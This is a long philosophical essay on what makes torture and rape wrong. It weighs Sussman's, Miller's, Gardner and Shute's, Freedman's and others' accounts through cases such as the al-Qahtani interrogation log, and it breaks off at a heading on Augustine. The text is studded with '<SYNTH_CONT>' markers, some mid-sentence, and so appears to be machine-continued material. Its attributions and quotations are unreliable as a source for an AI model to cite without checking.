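The prisoner can't pull his hand away, and the interrogator has made sure that he can end the pain only by giving his friend's name. The plan depends on the pain, so an anaesthetic would ruin it. The impulse that would make the prisoner pull his hand off a hot stove now pushes him towards betraying his friend. If he says nothing, he may feel that he is prolonging his own agony. If he gives the name, he will remember giving it, and his friend may go to prison.

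These situations can overlap. If the man at the stove says, "Apologise, or I'll hold it there," the brawl looks a little like the interrogation. Children who twist a classmate's arm until he says something humiliating are doing the same thing on a tiny scale, but hardly anyone would call that torture. So severity still matters, because the torturer can't do much of what Sussman describes without inflicting a lot of pain or other suffering.

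### What breaking the will means

Seumas Miller, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on torture, includes a similar idea in his definition. He defines torture as intentionally inflicting extreme physical suffering on a defenceless person who has not consented, and thereby intentionally and substantially curtailing the exercise of that person's autonomy. In his definition, the torturer's purpose is generally to break the victim's will.

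Miller distinguishes a minimal and a maximal sense of breaking the will. In the minimal sense, the victim stops deciding for himself about a narrow matter for a limited time. Miller imagines police torturing a thief to find out where he has hidden stolen goods. The thief knows they must release him within twenty-four hours. If he reveals the hiding place against his will, they have broken his will about the goods, but he will be back in charge of the rest of his life once they release him.

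Torture attacks the will in the maximal sense when the torturer's will replaces the victim's. The example is Winston Smith in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who ends by willingly betraying Julia, the woman he loves. Darius Rejali, in *Whom Do You Trust?*, warns against remembering only this ending. Smith grew up in a society that gave him almost no chance to develop his own character, and Rejali is surprised by how fiercely Smith resists.

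Miller also distinguishes torture from coercion. A robber who threatens to shoot gives his victim a bad choice, but the victim can still weigh it and sensibly hand over his wallet. Torture proper, according to Miller, starts where coercion has failed or where nobody intends to try it, and it targets the victim's ability to weigh choices. A police officer in apartheid South Africa who drove back a crowd with an electric cattle prod was coercing people who could still run away, whereas an officer who tied someone to a chair and used the same prod on them repeatedly was torturing them.

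The mere threat of torture therefore counts as coercion. In 2002 German police threatened to torture a kidnapper, and he told them where the child was. Gregory Fried notes in his review of Steinhoff's *On the Ethics of Torture* that the child was already dead. Miller accepts that coercion and torture overlap, since a prisoner may keep some control over whether to comply even while his captors are hurting him. An interrogator needs him to keep some, because a prisoner who can no longer think can't remember what the interrogator wants to know.

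The word "physical" in the definition is harder to defend. Michael Davis imagines a man who knows that torturers are hurting his friend in the next room to make the man talk. Davis argues that they aren't torturing the man himself, because he would suffer just as much if they were only pretending to hurt his friend, and that wouldn't be torture. Miller mostly agrees, because he thinks people can resist this kind of suffering more easily than pain in their own bodies. But he allows that it may be different for a parent and child, and that a mock execution may be torture, so his definition needs to be broader.

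Sussman's argument accounts for these cases better. He says torture works through the victim's "own affects and emotions", and a father's love for his daughter is as much his own as the pain in his hand. Torturers who threaten her use that love against him.

### Prisoners who never talk

Police officers beat James Finch, a notorious Australian criminal, while he was handcuffed to a chair, but he told them nothing. Steve Biko, the South African anti-apartheid activist, seems to have been ready to die rather than let his torturers break his will. The Stoics would have said that nobody could have conquered his will anyway.

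Miller offers these men as counterexamples to a passage in which Sussman says that a substitute for the torturer inside the victim takes over his whole outlook, until pleasing the torturer is all that matters. If torture always did this, Finch would not count as having been tortured. Miller is right about the passage, but the rest of Sussman's argument doesn't depend on it. A man who holds out for hours against his own longing for relief is a good example of someone whose torturer has set part of him against the rest.

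But Finch may have felt only contempt for the officers, with no sense of complicity. In that case torture can't require a feeling of collusion, and it would be better to say that the wrong lies in what the torturer is trying to do. Someone who forces his way into a house and then fails to open the safe has still broken in. If the wrong depended on success, we would also have to accept the ugly conclusion that a prisoner who talked after a minute has a greater complaint than one who endured a week of torture in silence.

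### Torturers who ask for nothing

Miller says only that torturers "in general" aim to break the will, because some torture to punish or for enjoyment rather than to get information. He thinks that even these torturers usually have to break the victim's will to achieve their purposes. He compares torture used as punishment with flogging. A court that orders ten lashes fixes the number in advance and the prisoner can count them, whereas a torturer sets no such limit.

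In *Mental Torture*, David Luban and Henry Shue (2011) describe torture as a process whose course the victim can't control. He can try to cooperate, but the torturer may not believe him, or may believe him and go on anyway. Luban and Shue quote from the log of Mohammed al-Qahtani's interrogation at Guantánamo Bay. On 11 January 2003, after fifty days of questioning, usually for twenty hours a day, his interrogators had his hair cut. He didn't resist until they came to his beard, and then he offered to talk about anything if they left it alone. They asked whether he would be honest about himself, he answered "if God wills", and they shaved off the beard. He began to cry when he talked.

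The shaving can't have hurt much, and it produced no information. Luban and Shue think such treatment was meant to show al-Qahtani that he was powerless and to undermine his sense of being someone who could act on his own beliefs. This is torture aimed at the will in general, and its individual steps aren't meant to make the victim meet a particular demand.

They contrast psychological torture with slavery. Slaves lived at the mercy of their owners but could still have hopes of their own, even if they would almost certainly never fulfil them. Psychological torture, they argue, breaks up the self that has these hopes. The contrast is too neat, because many owners tortured the people they enslaved, and many prisoners keep their hopes and beliefs under torture. Still, it identifies a difference between stopping someone from acting on his aims and attacking his ability to have any.

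It is harder to explain torture as an attack on the victim's will when the torturer is a sadist who just likes to watch people suffer. He doesn't care whether his victim obeys, begs or curses him, so he makes no demand that the victim could collude with. Calling begging a kind of submission seems forced if the sadist isn't interested in it. It is simpler to accept that this kind of torture is wrong mainly because it is extreme cruelty to someone helpless. That explanation returns to Shue's view, and partly to the view that suffering is what matters.

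### Steinhoff's robber

Steinhoff doubts that what Sussman describes is unique to torture. If a man with a gun stops you in a dark alley and demands your money, you probably don't calculate the odds that he is bluffing. You think "he's going to shoot me" and hand it over. The robber has used your fear just as the torturer uses pain, and you have carried out the act that harms you. Steinhoff concludes that robbery and torture differ only in degree in this respect. According to Fried, Steinhoff adds in his later book that people accept other practices that can break the will, such as plea bargaining and coercive detention.

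Sussman could accept much of this. Most people would rather lose fifty pounds to a pickpocket than to a mugger, and one reason may be that the mugger makes them hand it over. A defendant offered a plea bargain usually has a lawyer and some time to think. If a prosecutor frightens a defendant so badly that the defendant can't think, the plea bargain's likeness to torture is a good objection to it.

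But the robber's victim, though panicked, makes a decision he would have endorsed calmly, whereas the prisoner who names his friend does what he was most determined not to do. Miller's thief may not care deeply about the stolen goods, so in his case Steinhoff's comparison with robbery seems fair. Sussman's argument is therefore strongest when the torturer wants his victim to betray a person or a cause.

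### Whether torture is worse than killing

Sussman claims that torture bears a burden of justification "greater in degree and different in kind" from that of killing. This burden falls on the person who is thinking of torturing someone. He doesn't say that wrongful torture is worse than wrongful killing, that it is more important to prevent torture than murder, or that courts should punish torturers more severely than murderers.

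Steinhoff finds it baffling that a torturer should have to think torture worse than killing when an onlooker needn't. But familiar cases have the same structure. A man has a special reason not to betray his own wife, for example, yet he needn't care more about preventing betrayals than about preventing murders.

Steinhoff has a better argument. A dictator orders a prisoner either to kill one of ten innocent fellow prisoners or to torture one of them for two hours. If he refuses, all ten will die. Steinhoff thinks that if the prisoner chooses at all, he should choose torture, since all ten would surely prefer it. This is hard to deny, and it shows that torture does not always need more justification than killing. But the case lacks most of what Sussman objects to in torture, because the prisoner isn't trying to make his victim do anything and is doing what the victim would choose if he could.

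Steinhoff also argues that so many people feel torture is worse than killing because they can imagine pain but not being dead. A film of someone under torture therefore upsets them more than a film of a quick killing. A film of someone falling into a bath full of cockroaches might also upset them more, but nobody thinks the fall is worse than being killed.

Miller rejects any fixed ranking of torture and killing. He thinks a victim would presumably rather be dead while the torture lasts. But the torture may be brief and may not break the victim's will, and a long and happy life may follow, whereas killing ends all later choices. On the other hand, a torturer deliberately attacks the victim's autonomy, which a killer need not do, and torture can in principle last for the rest of someone's life. Miller seems right to conclude that torture may often be worse than killing but isn't always.

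The idea that torture needs a different kind of justification is easier to defend than the idea that it always needs a stronger one. Miller describes a case from the experience of John Blackler, a former Australian police officer. On a very hot day, a man stole a car with a three-year-old boy asleep in the back, abandoned it, and refused to say where. The boy had perhaps twenty minutes before he would die or suffer brain damage. Police beat the thief until he told them, and found the boy alive but badly dehydrated.

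Miller thinks the officers had a substantial moral justification. McMahan thinks someone responsible for a threat to innocent people can make himself liable to torture if it is necessary and proportionate, in which case torturing him doesn't wrong him. McMahan still wants the law to ban torture without exception, because such cases are so rare in practice. Fried opposes torture but concedes that it might be excusable in exceptional cases. He observes that we might give soldiers in a just war medals and a parade, but thinks we should recoil from doing the same for torturers, even those who rescue a child.

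Many people will recoil from what the officers did, as Fried does, while being very glad that they found the boy. If McMahan is right that the thief had no complaint, it is hard to see what there is to recoil from, apart from the risk of encouraging other officers. Sussman's explanation is that a soldier who shoots an attacker only stops him, whereas the officers had to use the body of a man already in their power to overrule him. That can be a terrible thing to do to someone even when he has left them no decent alternative.

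### "Torture lite"

If torture is an attack on the will, it shouldn't require methods such as burning. Some people use the term "torture lite" for sleep deprivation, stress positions, forced nakedness and similar methods, which they treat as less serious than "full-blown" torture. Jessica Wolfendale argued in 2009 that the distinction is a myth. Sussman agrees with her in *"Torture Lite": A Response* (2009), at least where the distinction rests on the severity of pain or the permanence of injury. Holding a stress position can hurt as much as a blow or a burn and sometimes does lasting damage. Extreme lack of sleep is excruciating and can kill within days, and interrogators can inflict it, like starvation, without hitting the prisoner. According to Technoccult's *The Psychology of Torture and the Future of Interrogation* (2010), Başoğlu found that combining such methods makes the effects of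 each one worse.

Stress positions are a clear example of what Sussman described in 2005. When guards make a prisoner stand for hours with his arms raised, his own weight and tired muscles hurt him, so it can easily seem to him that he is hurting himself.

In a footnote, Sussman raises a puzzle like Pruss's about flogging and mutilation. Most people reject these punishments, even for criminals who might reasonably prefer them to decades in prison, and Sussman says it isn't clear how to defend this. His theory helps a little, since prison restricts a man from outside and leaves him free to think what he likes about it. But flogging doesn't require anything of him either, so the theory explains the horror of torture better than that of flogging.

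Sussman also asks where rape and waterboarding would belong if the distinction were sound. Both involve direct force against the body, but arguably neither has to cause the sort of pain that people associate with torture. The assault seems to him primarily psychological, because so much depends on the victim's understanding of what another person is doing to them. That is plausible when the victim is awake, and it fits his comparison between torture and rape. But the unconscious victim in Morgan's example understands nothing and has no feelings that anyone could exploit. If her rapist gravely wrongs her, as nearly everyone believes, it can't be because he made her feel complicit in it.

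## Rape as the use of a person without regard to their will

The woman in Morgan's example is unconscious, so the rapist doesn't have to overcome her will. He acts as if it made no difference what she would want. Several philosophers think this is the central wrong in every rape, including when the victim is awake and refuses. In their view, the rapist treats someone who has the right to decide what happens to her body as though she had no such right.

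### The body at the centre of a person's domain

Shafer and Frye's idea of a domain is an early version of this view. As Morgan explains, the centre of the domain contains whatever makes someone a person, such as self-awareness, emotional and moral sensibility, and the ability to choose. The body is also at the centre, because Shafer and Frye think a person's body is the person, or at least the person's physical form. Life and health are very close to the centre, since nobody can pursue anything without them. Further out are the tools, materials and places people use in their projects.

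A colleague who borrows a stapler without asking intrudes at the edge of someone's domain. The philosopher Joan McGregor, who took up this idea of a domain in 1994, places burglary much further in, because a burglar enters a home, where people let down their guard and admit only those they choose. Rape intrudes further still. Shafer and Frye think it is wrong both because it attacks something near the centre of the victim's domain and because it uses her for purposes that are not hers.

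They add that rape gives the victim "a picture of herself as a being within someone's domain" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), when she should have a domain of her own. An unconscious victim receives no such picture, but the rapist has still made a decision that only she had the right to make, whether or not she finds out.

Morgan doubts that the idea can explain why rape is worse than other attacks on the body. If sex is near the centre because it matters so much to people's identity, it isn't near the centre for people who care little about it. If "central" means something that applies to everyone, it no longer follows that attacking what is central is especially grave, since a punch also lands on the body. So the domain explains well why the unconscious woman has a complaint, but leaves open why it is so serious.

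### A rape that nobody discovers

In *The Wrongness of Rape*, the legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute imagine a rape with none of the usual consequences. The victim has passed out from drink or drugs. The man uses a condom, doesn't injure her, and tells nobody. A bus kills him as he leaves the house, as it would have done even if he hadn't raped her. She never learns what he did, and her life continues exactly as it would have otherwise. Gardner and Shute call this the pure case because it contains only the wrong itself.

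1. The man gravely wrongs the woman. An act doesn't become innocent because nobody finds out about it.
2. He doesn't harm her, since her prospects are unchanged.
3. So harm can't be what makes this rape wrong.
4. Most rapes do cause terrible harm. Apart from physical injury, the harm depends on how the victim judges what happened to her. She may feel humiliated, for example, or stop trusting men. These reactions are usually reasonable and don't show that she is weak or superstitious.
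5. A reaction is reasonable only if there is something to react to. If rape were wrong only because victims reacted badly to it, they would have no reason to react badly. Something else must therefore be wrong with it, and the undiscovered case has that feature too.
6. This feature is not the violation of a property right, because people don't own their bodies in the way they own houses.
7. Useful things are valuable because they are useful to people, which matters only if people themselves are valuable. A person's basic value therefore can't consist in being useful. To treat people merely as something to use is to treat them as things. This part of the argument comes from Kant.
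8. A living body is part of a person. The rapist uses it merely for his own ends, and that is the basic wrong of rape.

The second step is open to doubt. In *Rethinking the Wrong of Rape* (2021), the philosopher Karyn Freedman quotes Antony Duff's view that a householder who never notices a burglary has still suffered a harm. One could think the same of the woman. Gardner and Shute are suspicious of this view because it seems to imply that the rape has spoiled her, as older moralists thought "fallen women" were spoiled. But Duff's householder has suffered a harm even if the burglar left the house spotless, so saying that the woman was harmed needn't imply that she was spoiled.

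The argument works without the second step. If the woman is harmed simply because the man violated her, then the violation explains the harm, but we still need to know what the violation consists in.

Gardner and Shute argue that the state may punish even a harmless rape under the harm principle, which many liberals accept and which allows the state to restrict people only to prevent harm. They say that the principle concerns the harm a law prevents, and that a law permitting such rapes would lead to more of them and to more fear. The state can therefore forbid them all without showing that each one harms its victim.

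### Why a body is not like a house

The idea that people own their bodies is attractive because it explains how someone can wrong the owner without doing any damage. Gardner and Shute illustrate this with an estate agent who has the keys to a client's house. While the client is on holiday, the agent takes some old clothes from the attic and gives them to a charity shop. The client had forgotten the clothes, had no use for them and never notices that they are gone, but the agent has still violated the client's rights. This case seems almost exactly parallel to the undiscovered rape.

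But Gardner and Shute think the reasons for property rights don't apply to bodies. One reason is that people generally put things to better use when whoever holds a thing can decide what happens to it. Another is that people come to see some of their belongings as extensions of themselves. The client had no use for the clothes and no attachment to them, but everyone benefits from a system in which estate agents can't help themselves to clients' belongings. A woman doesn't need to extend herself into her body, since it is already part of her. It would also be strange if her main complaint against a rapist were that he had undermined a useful system.

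Some people whose homes have been burgled say it felt like being raped. Gardner and Shute can make sense of this, because a home can become something like a larger body. But they think it would be a travesty to describe a rape as being like a burglary. Burglary can resemble an attack on the person because belongings can come to stand for their owner, while a person can't be an extension of their own belongings.

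They also think the property view concedes too much to the rapist. He could protest that the woman wasn't using her body at the time and that he returned it undamaged. She could reply that it was still hers, but they would still be arguing about who may use a useful object. Property rights can give way in such arguments, as when a government takes people's land to build a railway and compensates them. No public need could justify doing the same with sex. The old marital exemption in rape law gave husbands access to sex without their wives' consent, and it plainly protected no right of the wives.

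This is a good argument against treating the body as property, but many people who say "it's my body" mean that nobody else may decide what happens to it, not that it is a useful possession. Gardner and Shute accept this claim to autonomy as authority. They criticise the political philosopher G. A. Cohen for describing rape as borrowing someone's sexual organs, but even he allowed that property rights might not be the whole explanation. Some religious writers also deny that the body is property, for quite different reasons.

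### Being used and agreeing to it

People use one another all the time. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get to the airport, but he pays her, and he gets out if she refuses to take him, so he doesn't treat her merely as a means of transport. The man in the undiscovered case takes no account of the woman's aims and treats her as if she were a thing.

It is harder to see every rape as treating the victim as an object. Some rapists want their victims to feel terrified or humiliated, and objects can't feel either. Gardner and Shute make a similar point about ordinary assault. They argue that a man who grabs someone's arm to get his attention isn't treating him as an object, because objects don't pay attention. They reply that a rapist can treat a woman as an object even if he doesn't think of her as one. But if he sets out to humiliate her, his actions as well as his thoughts depend on her being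 a person.

In *Reasonable Reactions to the Wrongness of Rape*, Gardner (2017) still holds that rape treats a person as an object, but thinks he and Shute may have been wrong to focus so exclusively on "sheer use". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum had distinguished seven ways of treating people as objects, including using them as tools, treating them as interchangeable and denying their autonomy. Of these, denying autonomy seems to fit rape best. A man who ignores what an unconscious woman would want and a man who enjoys overruling a frightened woman both deny their victims any say in what happens to their bodies.

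Gardner and Shute's emphasis on use also makes it harder to explain why consent matters. On Shafer and Frye's simpler account, only a person can consent, so someone who takes care to get another person's consent isn't treating them as a thing. Gardner and Shute think this is too generous to the clients of prostitutes, because a client may have a woman's genuine consent and still use her purely for his own gratification. In their view, he does something objectionable but doesn't violate her right to sexual autonomy, because she consented.

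Their case for this right starts much like their case for property. They think people's value is best respected, on the whole, under a system in which each person controls sexual access to their own body by consent. If this were the only reason, the unconscious woman's right would depend partly on what was good for people in general, like the client's right to his forgotten clothes. But they also argue, in a way that concerns her directly, that respecting people includes treating them as able to make their own decisions, even bad ones.

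In *The Opposite of Rape*, Gardner describes two steps that lead from good sex to rape: treating someone as an object, and disregarding their lack of consent. Someone who sees nothing wrong with casual or paid sex can reject much of what he says about treating people as objects and still agree about consent. Disregard for consent is also what distinguishes a rapist from someone who pays for sex. So although Gardner and Shute call the use of a person the basic wrong, the victim's complaint seems to depend on her authority to refuse.

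Some legal scholars want to rely less on consent. McJunkin (2024) argues that relying on consent makes American rape law too broad in some respects and too narrow in others, and proposes founding the law on human dignity instead. On this proposal, dignity requires respect for persons, and it is hard to respect someone as a person without respecting their decision about whether to have sex. A law founded on dignity would therefore still need to treat consent as important.

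### What the act expresses

The philosopher Jean Hampton held that wrongful acts express something about their victims. If a man props a door open with a valuable violin, he treats it as junk, even if he claims to love music. People have a value that gives them a right to certain treatment. According to Morgan, Hampton thinks that anyone who violates this right represents the victim as less valuable than she is. Hampton calls this a moral injury.

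In Hampton's view, rape represents the "rapist as master and the victim as inferior object". This may help to explain why so many survivors say they felt worthless afterwards. But Hampton thinks the moral injury damages the acknowledgement of their value and leaves the value itself intact, just as a violin used to prop a door open is still a fine instrument.

Hampton also thinks that an act can do this even if the victim doesn't notice, because its meaning depends on how the wrongdoer behaves. That helps with the undiscovered case, but the idea of a message is rather strained when nobody receives it. A man who wrote a vile insult about a woman in his diary and then burned the diary would hardly have wronged her at all. By contrast, a man who rapes her while she is unconscious acts on his contempt for her right to refuse as well as expressing it. Hampton's account works best if the wrong lies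 in treating someone as inferior, with the message as a further injury to victims who learn what happened.

Common assault also treats its victim as someone whose refusal doesn't count, so Hampton needs another reason to think rape expresses much deeper contempt. Her reason is that people's humanity is closely connected to their sexuality.

### Sexual integrity and sexual self-making

Some people have little interest in sex, and others enjoy it without attaching much importance to it. If rape is grave because sex is central to the victim's sense of who they are, then raping one of these people might seem a lesser wrong. Archard (2007), in *The wrong of rape*, rejects this conclusion. He contrasts two ways of weighing people's interests, one of which implies that rape isn't seriously wrong, and defends the view that sexual integrity *ought* to be a central interest.

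If sexual integrity is an interest that people "ought" to have, its importance needn't depend on how much each person values sex. A celibate monk and a man who thinks of sex as a pleasant hobby can both have this interest. Archard also distinguishes being hurt from being wronged. According to Freedman, Archard accepts that the rape in the undiscovered case doesn't hurt its victim, but he can still hold that it violates her sexual integrity.

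A woman's right to refuse sex doesn't get weaker because she is unusually resilient, just as someone who would happily lend his bicycle to anyone still has the right to be asked. Recognizing this right doesn't require telling a survivor who says the assault didn't matter much to her that it should have mattered more, which may sound presumptuous. The right concerns what others owe her and doesn't have to imply anything about how she should feel.

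In a 2018 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Linda Martín Alcoff thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on consent, desire and the will, and should pay more attention to what sexual violations do to "our self-making capacities". People develop as sexual beings over many years, partly by finding out what they want and deciding what to make of it. Alcoff calls this sexual subjectivity and thinks trauma narrows its possibilities.

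A fourteen-year-old boy whose coach abuses him may not yet have any settled sexual wishes for the coach to override, and he may even have seemed to go along with the abuse. But the coach has interfered with his chance to find out for himself what he wants. Alcoff can explain what the boy has lost without assuming there is one normal kind of sexual life he should have had.

Alcoff's account is less helpful when a survivor's sexual life goes on much as before, or when the victim never learns of the rape. She does say that to violate someone can mean to infringe on them, including by stealth, as well as to break something, and this broader definition covers a rape the victim never discovers. But in that case the infringement has to explain the wrong, because the victim's self-making continues undisturbed.

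### Trauma that does not depend on a judgement

Freedman objects to the claim that trauma depends on how the victim judges what happened to her. The brain can detect danger before the person is aware of being afraid. In experiments, threatening images activated the amygdala, part of the brain's system for detecting threats, even though volunteers did not consciously see the images and reported no fear. When someone can't escape a threat, the brain keeps releasing stress hormones, which can change how it responds to danger afterwards. A survivor may sincerely believe she is fine and not understand why she can't sleep or why an unexpected touch makes her panic.

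Freedman thinks this can happen even to someone who was unconscious. She cites a 2002 study by Russell and Curran of 29 survivors of drug-facilitated rape, all of whom had extensive amnesia for it. Those who had lost consciousness did not have significantly less PTSD. In another study, a survivor with no other memory of the assault kept feeling hair on her face and found a particular smell overwhelmingly distressing. Freedman concludes that the woman in Gardner and Shute's example would eventually have symptoms too. She holds that this injury to the brain's response to threats is the central harm of rape and what makes it wrong.

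Freedman is right that some of the harm doesn't depend on a judgement. Gardner and Shute partly admit this in a footnote, where they allow that psychiatric injury may be an exception. But the evidence about unconscious victims is weak. A study of only 29 people can easily miss a real difference. Some people who remember nothing were partly awake at the time, because alcohol and some sedatives can prevent lasting memories without causing complete unconsciousness. The survivors in these studies also knew or suspected that someone had raped them, so we can't infer much from their symptoms about someone who never suspects anything. And if a deeply unconscious person's brain reacted to every invasion of the body, we would expect similar symptoms after much ordinary surgery.

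Suppose, though, that Freedman is right about the brain, and that a rapist gives his victim a drug that reliably prevents the injury. If that injury is what makes rape wrong, the drug removes what was wrong with the rape, which hardly anyone would accept. Freedman's own discussion of patients in a permanent coma supports this objection. She suggests that sexually penetrating such a patient might not count as rape, but says that if it did no injury it would still be a "harmless wronging". Once she allows that a sexual act can wrong someone without harming them, it is hard to see why the undiscovered rape couldn't do so as well.

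A woman who has sex with a man because he lied to her may not be in a threatening situation. If she isn't, Freedman thinks the sex isn't rape, even if the lie made her consent invalid, though she accepts that it may be a moral wrong. Many people would disagree if, for example, a man got into bed with a woman in the dark and pretended to be her husband.

Gardner had already defended the argument against a different critic. The legal scholar Bob Watt complained in *The Story of Rape* that Gardner's world didn't match the reality of people's everyday lives. Gardner took him to mean that the essay had treated the emotions as minor, and replied that an effect can be important even if it depends on an earlier wrong. Suppose someone cancels her taxi because a friend has promised her a lift to the airport. Her reliance may then be the best reason to keep the promise, but she relied on it because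 it was already a promise. Similarly, trauma may be the most important thing about a particular rape and still be a response to something that was already wrong.

Gardner also pointed out that emotions usually respond to reasons. Fear tends to fade, though it may do so slowly, when people learn there was nothing to be afraid of. He thought it condescending to regard survivors as passive victims of senseless feelings. But Freedman's baffled survivor shows that some reactions don't fade when the person knows she is safe. Gardner died in July 2019 (Collins and Duff, *John Gardner*, 2021), so he never answered Freedman. Still, he could have accepted her point about panic and sleeplessness, since his argument only requires that reactions such as outrage and humiliation be fitting.

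He also used his readers' outrage as evidence. Many people are appalled by the undiscovered rape, though few get upset about an imaginary lie that nobody hears or a promise that everyone forgets. This suggests that they think the rape is gravely wrong, not just technically wrong. A sceptic could reply that readers are reacting to ordinary rapes, which nearly always cause suffering, because they have trouble keeping the imaginary details in mind.

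A real case makes this reply less convincing. *Dead to the World* (Heyes 2016) mentions a man in Indiana who drugged and raped his wife over several years and filmed it. In 2014 a court sentenced him to twenty years, twelve of them suspended and eight under house arrest. A woman who discovers something like this learns that her husband had been wronging her for years before she found out.

Heyes also explains why losing the ability to sleep in safety is so damaging. She draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought that people need to withdraw from the world as well as act in it. Sleep lets people stop being anyone in particular for a while, and Heyes thinks they need this to be themselves during the day. After a Toronto anaesthetist assaulted semiconscious patients, some of them testified that they struggled to let down their guard. A survivor can sometimes avoid the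 street or house where she was raped, but she can't avoid sleep for long. If the attacker shared photographs, she may also feel that everyone who looks at her is seeing them.

None of this happens to the victim of the undiscovered rape, but it shows how much a victim may have to react to once she knows.

### What a sleeping person keeps

The philosopher Ann Cahill describes rape as eclipsing the victim's agency, her power to act and to have others respond to her as someone with wishes of her own. This describes well what happens to a victim who is awake and whose protests make no difference. But as Heyes observes, Cahill doesn't consider victims who are unconscious. A woman who is asleep isn't directing her conduct, so a rapist doesn't interrupt her in doing so. If the wrong lay in interrupting the exercise of autonomy, waking her and delaying her on her way to work would be worse than raping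 her in her sleep.

Her capacity for autonomy doesn't explain the wrong either. In the undiscovered case, she wakes up as able to reason and choose as she was the night before. The rapist violates her authority, which doesn't lapse when she falls asleep. Someone who forges a sleeping woman's signature on a contract usurps her authority too, even if the contract never takes effect and she never hears of it.

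Her capacity to choose may still be the reason she has this authority. Shafer and Frye argue that people have domains because they are persons who can choose, and Hampton argues that people have value because they are rational and autonomous. But a rapist can violate this authority without damaging the capacity it rests on.

| Account | What the rapist does | Sense of autonomy | Undiscovered case |
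|---|---|---|---|
| Shafer and Frye | Makes a decision that only the victim may make | Authority | Covered |
| Gardner and Shute | Uses a person as a thing, without her consent | Authority | Covered |
| Hampton | Treats the victim as too inferior to have a right to refuse | Authority | Covered |
| Archard | Violates the victim's sexual integrity | Authority | Covered |
| Alcoff | Damages the victim's ability to develop a sexual self | Capacity | Covered only if infringement is enough |
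| Cahill | Prevents the victim from acting and being heard | Exercise | Not covered |
| Heyes | Makes it hard for the victim to rest and to rebuild her life | Capacity and exercise | Not covered |
| Freedman | Injures the brain's response to threats | None | Covered only if the unconscious brain detects the threat |

One of Watt's examples separates authority from the exercise of autonomy more clearly. Mary asks her lover, John, to try having sex with her while she is asleep. Gardner finds such arrangements rather sleazy if the point is for her to be an object, but he insists that John is no rapist. Another man might do the same thing to his sleeping girlfriend without having asked. Neither woman is exercising her autonomy at the time, and both have the same capacity for it. The important difference is that Mary gave permission.

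Not every legal system would accept Mary's permission. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada heard a case about whether people can consent in advance to sexual activity that takes place while they are unconscious. According to Heyes, Canadian precedent requires active consent throughout, which an unconscious person can't give. This requirement can be defended without assuming that the exercise of autonomy matters. Mary's authority includes the right to change her mind, which she can't use while asleep. A court can reasonably refuse to let John rely on what she wanted an hour earlier, especially since a man who had never asked could claim that he had.

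## The soul as the thing that is harmed

People say that rapists and torturers wound their victims' souls. Nobody would say this about a forger who signs a sleeping woman's name, although he too usurps his victim's authority. The idea of authority sounds rather legal, and it can seem to miss how deeply rape and torture harm people.

Suppose a man raped a woman ten years ago. Her injuries healed within a month, and she now sleeps well, likes her work and trusts her own decisions. She may still feel that he damaged something in her other than her body or her mood, and she may call it her soul. Unlike a passing mood, her soul would be what she is, or the most important part of it. The idea of a damaged soul also makes sense of why people often compare rape and torture to killing, even when the victim lives to be ninety. If this is right, rape and torture damage the person herself, and not only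 something that belongs to her, such as an arm.

### What judges and psychoanalysts have meant

In March 1984 three young men in Punjab abducted a girl under sixteen and raped her. The trial court acquitted them and, without evidence, called her "a girl of loose character". In *State of Punjab v. Gurmit Singh* (1996), the Supreme Court of India convicted all three and rebuked the trial court for stigmatising her. Near the end of the judgment, the judges wrote that a murderer destroys his victim's body, whereas a rapist "degrades the very soul of the helpless female".

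They meant this kindly, and went on to urge courts to treat such cases with the utmost sensitivity and not to acquit because of small contradictions in a victim's evidence. Another judge, B. L. Hansaria, repeated the phrase within weeks in *Dharma vs. Nirmal Singh* (1996). Two more Supreme Court judges wrote in 2013 that a rapist "degrades and defiles the soul", according to TaxGuru's *Rape is morally and physically most reprehensible crime in society*.

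The judges in 1996 probably used "soul" as a more solemn word for personality, not as the name of an immaterial thing. Just before mentioning the soul, they wrote that rape is "often destructive of the whole personality of the victim". They also sentenced each man to only five years for the rape, partly because eleven years had passed and they assumed that the men and the girl had all married and settled down. They would hardly have assumed that if they had literally believed her soul was in ruins. A literal reading would also be awkward in India because many Hindus know the teaching of the *Bhagavad Gita* that weapons cannot cut the true self and fire cannot burn it.

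Psychoanalysts have used an even stronger phrase, "soul murder". The publisher's description of Shengold's *Soul Murder* (1991) traces the term to 1832 and the case of Kaspar Hauser, a youth of seventeen who had reportedly grown up alone in a cellar. In *Child Abuse and Deprivation Soul Murder*, Shengold (1979) used it to describe what parents do when they deliberately traumatise or deprive a child in their care. The child loses his identity and his hold on his own feelings. The damage lasts if the parent has interfered enough with his ability to think and to know. For example, a boy whose father beats him needs to believe that his father is good, so he may convince himself that the beatings never happened or that he deserved them.

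But Shengold also noticed that some of these children developed unusual strengths and gifts, which would be impossible if their souls had literally been killed. "Soul murder" is a figure of speech, which Shengold explained in terms of identity, feeling and thought.

Rape and torture may well harm the soul in the figurative sense, and a survivor may find no better word. But the phrase sums up other kinds of damage, and explaining why that damage is so grave still requires examining those. In the literal sense, the claim is that a non-physical part of the victim has changed for the worse. This would add something new if one person could do that to another, but several of the most influential writers on the soul thought that nobody could.

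### The soul that other people cannot reach

Socrates was tried in Athens in 399 BC for impiety and corrupting the young. In *The Apology of Socrates*, Plato has him tell the jurors that his accusers may kill or exile him but can't injure him, because "a bad man is not permitted to injure a better than himself". Socrates thinks the state of one's soul matters most. He believes his accusers are doing themselves the greater injury, because killing someone unjustly makes the killer's soul worse, not the victim's.

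On Socrates' view, the interrogator who burns the prisoner's hand ruins his own soul but does not harm the prisoner's. This has some plausibility, since a decent person who had to choose might well prefer to have been the prisoner than the interrogator. But it doesn't help to explain why the prisoner has a graver complaint than the man burned in the brawl, because on this view neither man's soul was harmed. Socrates can still say that the interrogator wronged the prisoner, but he can't measure the wrong by the harm to the prisoner's soul.

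The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who had been a slave, took a similar view of the will. In *The Discourses of Epictetus*, he imagines a man who refuses an order to reveal a secret, because refusing is in his power. When threatened with chains, the man answers that they will hold only his leg, and that "not even Zeus himself can overpower" his will. He says that prison will hold only his body. When threatened with beheading, he asks whether he ever claimed to have a head that nobody could cut off.

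This is admirable, but the questioner only makes threats, which Miller would call coercion, and the man is calm enough to joke about them. If he gave up the secret after days of pain without sleep, a strict Stoic would have to say that he chose to, since nobody can force a will. That is too harsh a judgment of a prisoner who talks after a week, even though the doctrine fits Steve Biko well.

### Augustine and the women of Rome

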